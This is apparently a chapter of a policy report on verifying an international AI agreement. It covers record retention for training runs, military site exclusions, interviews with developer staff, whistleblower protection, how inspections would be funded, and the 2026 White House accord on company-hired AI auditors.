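*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) argues that users of AI services that handle private data should be able to inspect each disclosure, because even limited outputs can reveal more than anyone intended. An inspection agreement could give developers the same right. The developer would see every answer before it left the building and could object within a day, but could not alter the answer.

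Cryptographic proofs could let the host withhold more, since a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that checking can itself expose sensitive data, and that known results limit how efficiently anyone can check some computations that consult an outside source, even without a privacy requirement. The inspectorate should expect proofs for only a few narrow claims. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving one of these, which version of a model is running, looked tractable with current methods.

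Daley proposes a standard called filterability for all such methods. It should be technically possible to separate the claim about compliance from all other information, and the inspected party should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. One study has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley concedes that this does not show the approach would work against a hostile state. For an agreement signed in 2027, it seems reasonable to use automated answers for data, code and safety tests, and to keep supervised viewing for cases where an answer makes no sense.

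### Which records to keep, and for how long

Inspectors can check a run afterwards only if its records survive. Rerunning the training between two neighbouring checkpoints requires the code, the exact data in its original order, the random numbers the program used and the internal state of the training software. For reinforcement learning, it also requires the model's attempts and their scores, because the run produces its own data.

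The longer the interval between checkpoints, the longer it takes to rerun the training between them. One hour of pre-training on the reference run takes 100,000 chip-hours, so a secure facility with 1,000 chips could rerun it in about four days. Rerunning a whole day of training would take the same facility 100 days.

| Record | Retention period | How tampering would show |
|---|---|---|
| All fingerprints | Life of the agreement | The host's and inspectorate's copies differ |
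| Code, configuration and change logs | Five years after the run ends | The file no longer matches its fingerprint |
| Compute logs | Five years after the run ends | Totals disagree with power readings |
| Hourly checkpoints | 30 days | A rerun from one does not produce the next |
| One random pair of neighbouring checkpoints for each day | One year after the run ends | As above |
| Training data, including model attempts and scores | One year after the run ends | A sampled block does not match |
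| Safety-test questions, answers and scores | Five years after the run ends | Repeating the test gives clearly different scores |

The inspectorate should choose the daily pair only after the developer has filed that day's fingerprints, so that the developer can't prepare a compliant hour in advance. This follows a suggestion by Baker and colleagues that inspectors sample from fingerprints without seeing the data. They also warn that a developer could splice together records of different runs. Random sampling would probably miss the few false joins, so software should run a test that takes little compute on every hourly checkpoint before it is deleted, such as checking for sudden jumps in the parameters.

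Storing the checkpoints is affordable. Each checkpoint might take 32 terabytes if it includes everything needed to resume training. Baker and colleagues use prices of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive and $2 for an hour on an H100. At those prices, the drives for two copies of the checkpoints in the table would cost about $2.8 million, while pre-training would cost $576 million.

The stronger objection to long retention is secrecy. Daley points out that a host must consider what a rival could infer from stored data with future tools. Baker and colleagues see the other side of this, which is that a developer may hesitate to cheat if better methods could expose the fraud years later. Leaving the files with the developer and giving inspectors only the fingerprints meets most of both concerns. CSET's *AI Verification*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly suggests fingerprints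 of a system's software as a lasting record for inspectors. A draft clause:

> The developer keeps two copies of each listed record, in separate buildings on the host's territory, and files a fingerprint of the record within one hour of creating it. The host and the inspectorate both seal the storage, and neither may open it alone. If no copy matches the filed fingerprint, the chip-hours that the record covered count as undeclared.

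The last sentence deals with suspiciously timed fires and disk failures. A developer that loses an hour of records loses credit for 100,000 chip-hours, which is well below the trigger for a covered run, but one that loses three days of records must explain an undeclared covered run. Records should be kept longer if another covered run starts from the same model, because inspectors will need them to check the later run's total.

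### Military and intelligence facilities

Both governments will want to close some sites completely. They could define the exclusion by purpose, by building or by the number of chips.

Purpose is the worst basis for an exemption, because a defence contract could then exempt almost any large run. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a growing set of partnerships between arms makers and AI companies. Help Net Security lists Anduril's partnership with OpenAI, Palantir's with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin's with Meta.

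Excluding a whole building from inspection is easier to police, as long as the developer keeps covered training runs out of it. Developers would have to separate government work from large training runs before the agreement took effect, since one cluster may now be used for both.

Even then, the agreement needs a limit on excluded chips. A covered run takes 7 million chip-hours, so 10,000 excluded H100-equivalents could complete one every 29 days. Keeping a country below one covered run a year would mean excluding no more than about 800 chips, and no military is likely to accept so few. Above that number, the parties should keep the contents of the computation off limits to inspectors but still measure the site from outside. The United Nations brief mentions tamper-detecting meters for power and for traffic between chips. These meters can't reveal what a program is calculating. Slow connections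 between the chips, which the MIRI draft also allows, would largely limit such a site to running finished models.

The locations of military data centres may also be secret, because a rival could use them to choose targets. Harack and colleagues describe special hardware that would allow close monitoring of chips but make it impossible to locate them accurately. Negotiators should not count on having this hardware for a first agreement. Until it exists, a government that wants to hide a site's location is asking its rival to accept the chips there on trust.

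### Why research data can't be a general exception

The American law that implements the Additional Protocol has a conditional exclusion for research data. A general version of that exclusion in an AI agreement would remove six of the seven items in the first table, leaving only the physical cluster open to inspection. Training code, data, settings and checkpoints are the materials and results of research. Compute logs show which experiments a company ran, and safety tests are research on the finished model.

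Inspectors could then count the reference run's 100,000 chips and monitor its power use for 120 days, but they could estimate the run's size only roughly because they would not know the chips' utilisation. They also could not tell whether the chips had trained one model or two, whether the final model was the declared one, or whether the developer had tested it.

Developers do need protection for ideas they have not yet used, and most of their research has no direct connection to a covered run. A narrower exclusion can protect it:

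For a covered run, the host may withhold the content of a listed record but not its existence, date, size or fingerprint. A host that withholds content must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question before the visit ends. Inspectors may not examine records of other research unless data or parameters from that research entered a covered run.

A developer could abuse the last sentence by labelling part of a covered run as separate research. The compute logs would probably expose this, because the covered run would start from parameters or use data that no declared job had produced. If a host withholds the content of most records at every visit, the parties should treat that pattern as a reason to review the list of items, even if each refusal has a good reason.

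## The right to interview staff

Inspectors who aren't allowed to read a setting in the change log can still ask the engineer who changed it. Suppose that on day 64 of the reference run the developer stops training for nine hours and restarts with a different mix of data. Inspectors can confirm this from the change log and the power readings, but they can't tell why it happened. The engineer might explain in five minutes that a batch of corrupted code in the training data was making the model worse, and name the files. Inspectors can then check whether the developer removed those files from the dataset.

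Interviews can also turn up work that nobody declared. A technician who replaces failed chips usually knows which halls are busy, even without knowing what the chips there are computing. Separate accounts may conflict. If one engineer says the run started from random parameters and another says it started from last spring's model, at least one is wrong, and inspectors know to examine the first checkpoint closely. But a conflict is only a lead, because few people understand a whole run and honest people misremember dates.

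Baker and colleagues count interviews as one of six largely independent layers of verification. Interviews rely on the fact that many people struggle to tell the same lie consistently. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and these lists probably leave out data-centre staff. Interviews also help protect the instruments, because inspectors can question the people who would have to be involved in tampering with a recorder or a chip. They are much less effective if a state confines the secret to a small, loyal and closely watched group.

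As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people know why a change was made. If inspectors ask an engineer about a change to the training code, the engineer may truthfully answer that an AI agent made it. Inspectors would then need the agent's log of the task, so the agreement should list such logs among the records a developer keeps.

### Chemical plants, Iraq and Iran

Part II of the Verification Annex to the *Chemical Weapons Convention* allows inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to interview any of a facility's personnel to establish relevant facts, in the presence of the host's representatives. The host may object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists, the team puts the question in writing and the host replies. Inspectors may record any refusal in the part of their report that covers the host's cooperation.

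This procedure is well suited to clearing up paperwork at a declared plant. Nobody knows how well it would expose a hidden programme, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An inspector who presses a question also gets the answer from the government instead of the employee.

The convention has a broader rule for investigating alleged chemical attacks, which lets inspectors interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical personnel, according to Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. That rule selects people by what they may know rather than by who employs them, and this is also the better test for an AI agreement.

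The UN Security Council went much further in Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002. Iraq had to give inspectors from the IAEA and a UN commission, UNMOVIC, "immediate, unimpeded, unrestricted, and private access" to anyone they wished to interview. The inspectors could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, exclude Iraqi observers, and help interviewees and their families leave the country.

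Few Iraqis agreed to private interviews. In February 2003 the head of the IAEA reported four interviews without an Iraqi observer, but the interviewees had taped them. On 7 March UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, before interviewing anyone abroad.

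Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme, so scientists who denied that these existed were probably telling the truth. Their denials persuaded few people in Washington. An interview can reveal a violation, but a denial is weak evidence of compliance, especially when the listener expects the witness to be afraid.

The IAEA's founding Statute gives inspectors access at all times to "any person" as necessary, but neither the agency's standard safeguards agreements nor the Additional Protocol spells out such a right. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, writes in *IAEA Safeguards* that its staff apparently did not feel able to rely on the Statute. Scher and colleagues cite interviews with operators during complementary access as a precedent for their own clause.

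Without a binding right to interview staff, the IAEA failed to get several interviews it sought in Iran. In August 2005 it asked to meet the former and current heads of a project at the Gchine uranium mine. It met only the current head, who had taken over in 2002 and so could not speak at first hand about the earlier years. It also asked to interview two officials involved in buying equipment for a research centre at Lavisan-Shian, but by May 2008 it had still not met one of them. The agency's Board had called for more openness in 2006, but Goldschmidt notes that such requests do not bind a state unless the Security Council backs them. For years the IAEA also sought a meeting with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist it linked to alleged weapons work. Iran never agreed, and assassins killed him in 2020.

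Even the interviews that took place could be nearly worthless. Goldschmidt writes that the meeting typically comes months or years after the request, in an office the host runs, possibly through a local interpreter, with several officials watching and probably a state camera running. Iran made its own tapes and agreed only to keep copies in the country under IAEA seal, so analysts in Vienna could not study them. Goldschmidt proposed a temporary protocol for states that had broken their safeguards agreements. It would require access to people within 24 hours, at their workplace or another relevant place, and let the agency bring interpreters and make recordings.

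### Proposals for AI

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors interview key staff about their security concerns. The interviews would be semi-structured, with a fixed list of questions and room for follow-ups. They would take place in neutral locations with guarantees of safety, and Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could begin within a year. They see interviews as more flexible than most technical methods, which can verify only narrow claims. For example, an inspector can ask whether a team takes its safety commitments seriously, which a power meter can't measure.

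Article IX of the MIRI draft uses interviews to enforce its ban on certain AI research. American and Chinese officials would question researchers who used to work on banned topics or now work on closely related ones. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". The two countries would also track where such researchers work, and would place embedded auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The article does not specify how much notice researchers would get, where interviews would take place, whether they would be recorded, or whether researchers could refuse.

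Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Interviewing all 5,000 for an hour twice a year would take 10,000 hours, which about 11 full-time interviewers working in pairs could cover, not counting travel and preparation. Interviews on that scale are manageable, but the embedded auditors would fit badly in an agreement that permits large runs, because they would sit among the researchers and hear plans for the next model. Resident inspectors in a data centre already learn a good deal from casual contact with staff.

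Baker and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme. The developer regularly sends relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectorate secures. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a longer visit does not give away an informant. Each employee can privately read the developer's declarations about their own work and say whether they are correct. The two sides agree on the questions beforehand, and employees can tell the company if an inspector presses them for anything else.

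Staff can easily rehearse answers to agreed questions. These questions are useful mainly because everyone involved in a deception has to lie face to face, more than once, and some people will not. Contradictions tend to emerge in follow-up questions, so it seems best to agree on the subjects and a few opening questions, and to let inspectors follow up freely within those subjects.

### Choices the clause must settle

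The two sides will probably start far apart on nearly every term.

| Choice | What a host is likely to want | What inspectors are likely to want |
|---|---|---|
| Who may be called | Current employees on the declared run | Contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees as well |
| Who picks | The developer | Inspectors, from a complete list |
| Notice | A week | Two hours |
| Place | A company meeting room | An office the inspectorate controls, or another country |
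| Others present | A state official and a company lawyer | Nobody, or a companion the interviewee chooses |
| Recording | By the host | By the inspectorate |
| Subjects | Written questions agreed in advance | Anything relevant to compliance |
| Refusal | The company may refuse for its staff | Only the interviewee may refuse |
| Translation | The host's interpreter | The inspectorate's interpreter |
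| Afterwards | The company asks staff what they said | No questioning and no retaliation |

The clause needs to cover former staff because of cases like Gchine, where the person who knew the early history had moved on. Otherwise, a developer could put an engineer out of reach by transferring them. But the host can't easily order former employees to attend, so for them the clause can only give permission and remove legal obstacles.

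Inspectors need a staff list to choose interviewees, but a list of a company's best engineers would help a rival's recruiters and spies. American law on the Additional Protocol already puts personnel data largely off limits. The developer could instead give inspectors a list of numbered roles and file a cryptographic fingerprint of the matching names, with a random string added to each name. Inspectors pick a number, and on the day of the interview the developer proves that the person who arrives is the one it originally listed. Baker and colleagues suggest detecting impostors or missing people by checking whether people know what their role requires and whether the number of staff is normal for the work.

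The chance of learning about a violation depends heavily on how many people inspectors interview. Suppose 300 people worked on the run, 10 of them know of a violation, and each of the 10 has a 20% chance of revealing it in an interview. If inspectors interview 30 people at random, they have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the 10, but only an 18% chance of learning of the violation. If they interview all 300, that chance rises to 89%. The 20% is an assumption, and the calculation treats each person's decision as independent, which a disciplined conspiracy would try to prevent. But the comparison favours short interviews with everyone over long ones with a few. At half an hour each, 300 interviews take 150 hours, or 25 days for a pair of interviewers who see 12 people a day.

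Short notice matters less for interviews than for site visits, because a developer can coach its staff months ahead. Twenty-four hours' notice is enough for most interviews. After an anomaly, inspectors should be able to question the staff on shift separately within two hours, before they can compare accounts.

An interpreter can distort an answer without lying, by smoothing over a hesitation or turning "we were told to stop" into "we stopped", so the inspectorate should bring its own interpreters. In attended interviews, the host can have a second interpreter listen and correct mistakes on the spot.

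### Attended and private interviews

Hosts have good reasons for wanting a representative present at interviews. The interviewer may work for a rival's government and could ask about unreleased methods or try to recruit the employee. An engineer may also reveal a trade secret by accident, since people explaining a technical problem usually say more than they need to. Some employees would also prefer to have a witness who could confirm to their own security service what they did not say. Several Iraqi scientists wanted to tape their interviews, perhaps for the same reason, though Iraqi officials may have told them to.

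The argument for private interviews is that employees are unlikely to accuse their employer while its representatives are in the room. Even a silent lawyer can take notes. By attending, the developer also learns what inspectors suspect and can prepare the next witness.

But holding interviews in private only partly protects staff. If inspectors call in one engineer and return two days later with a precise question, the company can guess who talked. A state can also question the engineer on the evening of the interview. The equal-length visits for everyone are therefore important, and inspectors should wait before using a tip and find a second route to the same evidence, such as a random check that happens to cover it.

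Attended interviews work well for asking about a restart or a change of data, since a second engineer can correct errors and the company can stop unrelated questions. Private interviews are better for asking whether anybody hid something. An observer could watch a private interview through a window, without hearing it, to see whether anyone makes threats or hands over a device. Nobody should record a private interview, because the recording could later identify an informant.

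None of this would make a private interview safe in a country whose government is behind the violation. The only real protection for interviewees there would be to leave the country with their families, and Iraq's experience suggests that few would accept an offer to do so in time. Private interviews are therefore likely to work better when a company is deceiving its government than when the government is cheating, and the parties should not accept weaker forms of other inspection measures in exchange for them.

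### Confidentiality agreements and secrecy laws

An engineer who wants to answer inspectors' questions may still be legally forbidden to. Most technical staff sign confidentiality agreements, and a company can sue or dismiss those who break them. The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to pass on a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but only if they disclose it to American officials or a lawyer. An American company also needs a licence before it shares controlled technology with foreign persons, even inside the United States, as Scher and colleagues mention in another context. China's counter-espionage law, widened in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, which could easily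 include the details of a training run.

Whistleblower laws fill little of this gap. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess serious risks when they report to state or federal authorities or inside the company. The preamble to the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Neither was designed for interviews with foreign inspectors. Both parties would need to pass laws making it lawful for employees to answer truthfully on agreed subjects, whatever they have signed.

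Article X of the MIRI draft provides much of the protection that interviewed staff need. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible information about a violation. It also covers their family members and close associates who are at risk. Parties must prevent retaliation, which includes dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, cancelled visas and restrictions on movement. The article voids confidentiality agreements that would limit such a disclosure. Parties also offer asylum and safe travel documents. Any mistreatment of a whistleblower is a violation of the agreement.

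The drafters added these terms because nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or IAEA safeguards protects informants from their own government. As precedents for asylum, they cite a 1949 US law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. They leave out cash rewards, which might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues are more open to rewards and point to the US financial-markets regulator, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. The drafters' caution seems right for an agreement between rival powers, since a reward would be hard to tell from a bribe by an intelligence service.

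Article X has two gaps. First, it protects people who report violations, but most interviewees will have none to report, so an engineer who explains why the team changed the data would still be breaking a confidentiality agreement. Second, its rule that both governments receive everything unfiltered endangers informants. Read literally, the rule means that if a Chinese engineer reported a Chinese violation, the technical body would have to give China the report and perhaps the engineer's name, which the same article requires the body to protect. The sharing rule needs an express exception for the identity of sources.

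### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate independently.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team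 members*, 2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak reports being told, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and adds, "Talking to METR was my job." *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the joint letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable, and reports removing sensitive details before sharing documents. In Wang's case, the letter says that OpenAI had granted access to an executive's email for recruiting, that Wang had asked for this access to be removed, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

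OpenAI has not published its findings, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Only Korbak's case directly involves contact with an outside evaluator. The letter's claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak comes from people with a grievance. METR was there at OpenAI's invitation, whereas inspectors under a treaty would have rights of their own.

Even so, the episode is a good argument for express protection, whoever is right. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the employee whose job was to talk to the evaluator describes them as unfinished. A written list of permitted subjects would have made a breach easy to prove if OpenAI is right, or given Korbak a defence if not. Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Staff who speak to a rival government's inspectors would face much greater suspicion, and it would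 be unreasonable to expect them to be candid with only an unwritten norm to protect them.

The clause should protect employees' answers on listed subjects but leave the company free to punish employees who transfer files without authorisation. If protection were total, an employee could copy a model's parameters, mention a safety concern to an inspector and claim immunity.

### A draft clause

> Inspectors may interview anyone who has worked on a covered run, or at its site, in the past two years, including contractors. They choose from a complete list of numbered roles. The developer makes current staff and contractors available within 24 hours, or within two hours if they are on shift. Former staff may decline. Inspectors may ask about dates, sites and chips; the origin of data and parameters; changes of method; safety tests; and any instruction to mislead inspectors or withhold information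 from them. Except in private interviews, the host and the developer may each send one representative, who may object that a question falls outside the listed subjects but may not answer for the interviewee. Each person on the list who still works for the developer or a contractor attends one private 30-minute interview during the run, in an office the inspectorate controls. Nobody records it. An interviewee may bring a companion of their choice and may decline any question. If they decline one, the developer offers another person with the same knowledge, or a record that answers the question. No contract or law of either party penalises a truthful answer on a listed subject, and nobody may require interviewees to reveal what they said in private. If the developer dismisses, demotes or involuntarily transfers an interviewee within 12 months, it must show the standing panel that the interview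 was not the reason.

The panel is the three-member body proposed for disputes over access. Requiring the employer to give reasons matters because an employee can rarely prove the employer's motive, as the OpenAI dispute illustrates. An employer with good grounds for a dismissal would already have them on file.

### Signs of a failing clause

Inspectors can detect rehearsed answers most easily from their wording. Engineers who experienced the same hardware failure will describe it differently and disagree about small things, so five accounts with the same phrases in the same order suggest a script. Inspectors can test this by asking about a related detail that nobody would think to prepare, such as who was on shift or what the team tried first. Some preparation is innocent, since any company lawyer will tell staff to keep their answers short.

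Unavailable staff are easier to count. If about 10% of employees are away on a normal day, the chance that five or more of 12 randomly chosen people are away is less than one in 200. An illness going round the office or a public holiday could explain that many absences once. If the missing people are repeatedly those who worked on the days with odd power readings, the inspectorate should ask for them by number and delay its findings on the run until it has met them.

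Other signs take longer to appear. Refusals may cluster in one team, host representatives may object to most follow-up questions, or people may leave the company soon after their private interviews. An inspectorate should publish yearly totals of these events for each party, without names, so that neither government can dismiss a pattern as a few isolated cases. Complete silence is the hardest result to interpret. If hundreds of private interviews produce no complaint, even about a minor error in a declaration, then either the developer keeps exceptionally good records or its staff do not believe the promise of protection. Inspectors could test this by checking a declaration they know contains a small, honest mistake and seeing whether anyone who should have noticed it speaks up.

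## Who pays

Inspecting the reference run would probably cost 5 to 8% as much as pre-training. A leading developer or a large government could afford that, so the cost clause matters mainly for how it affects each side's behavior. Whoever funds the inspectors can withdraw that funding, and a party that pays nothing for an inspection has little reason to limit what it asks for.

### A budget for the reference run

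The computing costs in the table are based on an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, the figure Baker and colleagues use. Prices vary with contract length, and at $3 the computing costs would be 50% higher.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' pay | 11 people for a year, three of them senior AI engineers | $2.1–10 million |
| Travel | Nine visits by a team of four, at $10,000 a person | $0.4 million |
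| Instruments | $1,000 for each of 12,500 servers | $12.5 million |
| Storage of checkpoints | Two copies | $2.8 million |
| Developer's staff time | Five senior engineers for a year | $2.5–15 million |
| Re-running 1% of pre-training | 2.88 million chip-hours | $5.8 million |
| **Total without a pause** | | **$26–46 million** |
| Each day of a full pause | 2.4 million chip-hours | $4.8 million |

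Pre-training costs $576 million at the same price. The figures for travel, instruments and the developer's staff time are guesses. The instruments would also serve later runs.

A secure facility with 1,000 chips, running for all 120 days of pre-training, could re-run 1% of it, or about 29 hours of the original work. If 10% of the hours in the record were false, 29 random hours would have a 95% chance of including at least one false hour. If only 1% were false, the chance would fall to 25%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 hours and $60 million. Re-runs are therefore a reasonable thing to pay for to detect large frauds, but detecting small ones this way is expensive.

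Salaries are a small part of the total cost, though they are the part governments usually try to hold down. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the annual pay of IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. The team of 11 would cost $0.9 to $1.4 million a year at the inspectors' rates and $5.5 to $33 million at the engineers'. An idle hour on the reference cluster costs $200,000, so an expert who avoids one needless three-day pause by telling a disk failure from a hidden job saves $14.4 million.

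Most of the team doesn't need that expertise, because counting servers and checking seals is ordinary inspection work. The budget therefore assumes three engineers at industry pay and eight other inspectors at the usual rates. An international organisation may find even this hard to accept, since the engineers could earn more than its director.

High pay also doesn't remove the temptation of a later job with the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction. If an inspectorate barred a departing engineer from working for any inspected developer for a year, it would probably have to pay the engineer's salary for that year, which would be at least $500,000.

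### Contributions from governments

The IAEA pays for safeguards mostly from its regular budget, to which every member contributes according to an agreed scale. Under Article XIV of its Statute, decisions on the amount of the budget need a two-thirds majority. The United States pays about a quarter of the budget, so it has far more influence than its one vote gives it.

From the mid-1980s until 2003, the main contributors held the budget to zero real growth, while the amount of nuclear material under safeguards kept rising. Members then agreed on a substantial increase. The agency also relies on voluntary contributions, which donors can direct to projects they favour. Late payment is also a problem, because a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years' contributions. The reference run takes nine months from the first day of training to release, so under the same rule a government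 could withhold its money for two such runs in a row and still vote.

The IAEA spent roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards worldwide in the early 2020s. On the assumptions above, an AI inspectorate would spend $21 to $29 million on the reference run, excluding the developer's own costs. Inspecting about seven runs of that size a year would therefore cost as much as that safeguards spending.

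The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues also uses assessed contributions. Under Article III.5, only members of the Executive Council pay into the regular budget, and the council sets their shares. The council adopts the budget by consensus, so either the United States or China can block it.

The effect of a blocked budget depends on the kind of agreement. The MIRI draft requires inspectors to approve each monitored run in writing, so the runs couldn't start without paid inspectors. Under an agreement that permits large runs, work would go ahead even if no inspector arrived, so a government could escape inspection by refusing to fund it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sees the same weakness in a proposed American framework under which a government centre would evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its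 deadline, so the number of models evaluated before release would depend on the centre's staffing.

A default budget would remove most of the incentive to block a new one. If the parties couldn't agree, last year's budget would continue, adjusted for inflation and the number of declared runs. Each party could also deposit a year's contribution in advance, so that a late payment wouldn't immediately stop inspections.

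### Each side bears its own costs

Paragraph 15 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, divides the costs of safeguards. The state and the agency each pay for carrying out their own duties. The agency reimburses the state or a company for extraordinary expenses caused by a specific agency request, provided that the agency agreed to do so beforehand. It always pays for additional measurements or samples that its inspectors request. A state that isn't a member of the agency reimburses the agency for all its safeguards costs.

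This arrangement requires few invoices, but it encourages each side to waste the other's money. Inspectors who don't pay for an engineer's time may ask for more of it than they need, and the host can save money by providing one escort when three would make the visit faster. The rule on additional samples partly corrects this. In an AI inspection, the closest equivalent to taking additional samples is re-running parts of the training. If the inspectorate pays for re-runs from a fixed budget, it has a reason to choose carefully which hours of training to re-run.

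The safeguards agreement also limits the amount of inspection directly. For an ordinary reactor, it allows at most a sixth of an inspector-year of routine inspection, or 50 inspector-days of up to eight hours each. Two resident inspectors working weekdays through the reference run's 180 days of training, plus four three-day visits by a team of four, would use about 300 inspector-days. A similar ceiling would protect a developer from unlimited requests, but it would have to be several times higher than a reactor's and rise automatically after an anomaly.

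An AI agreement needs a separate rule for accidents. An inspector who trips a power switch could stop work worth $200,000 an hour. The nuclear agreement forbids inspectors to operate a facility themselves and leaves most damage claims to international law. The AI agreement should include the same prohibition and require the inspectorate to carry insurance, because a developer can't easily sue a foreign government.

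### The inspected state pays, in money or in kind

Under Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state pays to destroy its own chemical weapons and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for international verification of their storage and destruction. This is reasonable, since the states that built the weapons created the work. But in 2001 the inspectorate ran short of money and cut back its inspections, partly because states with chemical weapons were late reimbursing it. Russia also couldn't readily afford to destroy its weapons, and the United States spent about $1 billion on a single Russian destruction plant.

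Requiring the host to pay for AI inspections would put most of the cost on the country with the most covered runs. The rival's inspectors could impose costs without bearing any, and the host would have a financial reason to dispute every visit. Charging the host makes more sense as a consequence of misconduct. If a re-run doesn't reproduce the declared checkpoint, the host could reasonably pay for the further re-runs needed to find out why.

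Under the INF Treaty and New START, the host paid for visiting teams' meals, lodging, work space and local transport. Both countries hosted inspectors, so their costs roughly balanced and they could do without reimbursement. The chemical weapons inspectorate instead reimburses the host for such services.

Payment in kind works well for lodging and transport but badly for anything that affects the findings. A host that supplies the office can listen to conversations there, and one that supplies the computers for a re-run can alter the result. Even transport gives the host some control, since a slow bus uses up inspection time. The host should therefore provide in-kind services only outside the site, and the inspectorate should bring its own computers, interpreters and instruments. The exchange of services would also become uneven if one country had 20 covered runs a year and the other had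 five.

### Fees from developers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. The annual fee for an operating power reactor was a little over $5 million in the mid-2020s, and the commission also charges more than $300 an hour for inspections and licence reviews. But a company can't choose a cheaper inspector or dismiss a strict one, because Congress sets the commission's budget and the commission assigns its own staff.

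Hourly fees give plant operators a reason to keep their records in order, since inspections then take less time. They also give the industry a reason to lobby for fewer inspection hours. That pressure would be stronger in AI, where a handful of developers might pay most of the fees.

A levy on declared chip-hours would be simple to administer. The reference run uses up to 432 million chip-hours in training, so a levy of 5 to 7 cents per chip-hour, about 3% of the assumed rental price, would cover the inspectorate's cost of $21 to $29 million. The levy would give developers a slight incentive to under-declare. Hiding a run of 7 million chip-hours would save a developer less than $500,000, and its other reasons for hiding the run would matter far more.

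Developers should pay the levy to their own government, which then pays the inspectorate. If developers paid the inspectorate directly, American developers would be sending money to an organisation half controlled by China, and any developer might expect something in return.

### Auditors hired by the companies

A company-paid model is taking shape in the United States now. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

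- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the government announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

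The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December. They will also publish a timetable for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by the same date.

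An auditor hired on time could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the audits have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, and the auditor could still be asking for documents a year later.

The reported commitments also don't specify whether an auditor may read training logs, test an unreleased model, visit a data centre or interview staff without a manager present. Even the auditor's task is unclear. Mascellino says the auditor assesses the company's controls, while The Straits Times describes a much larger job, assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

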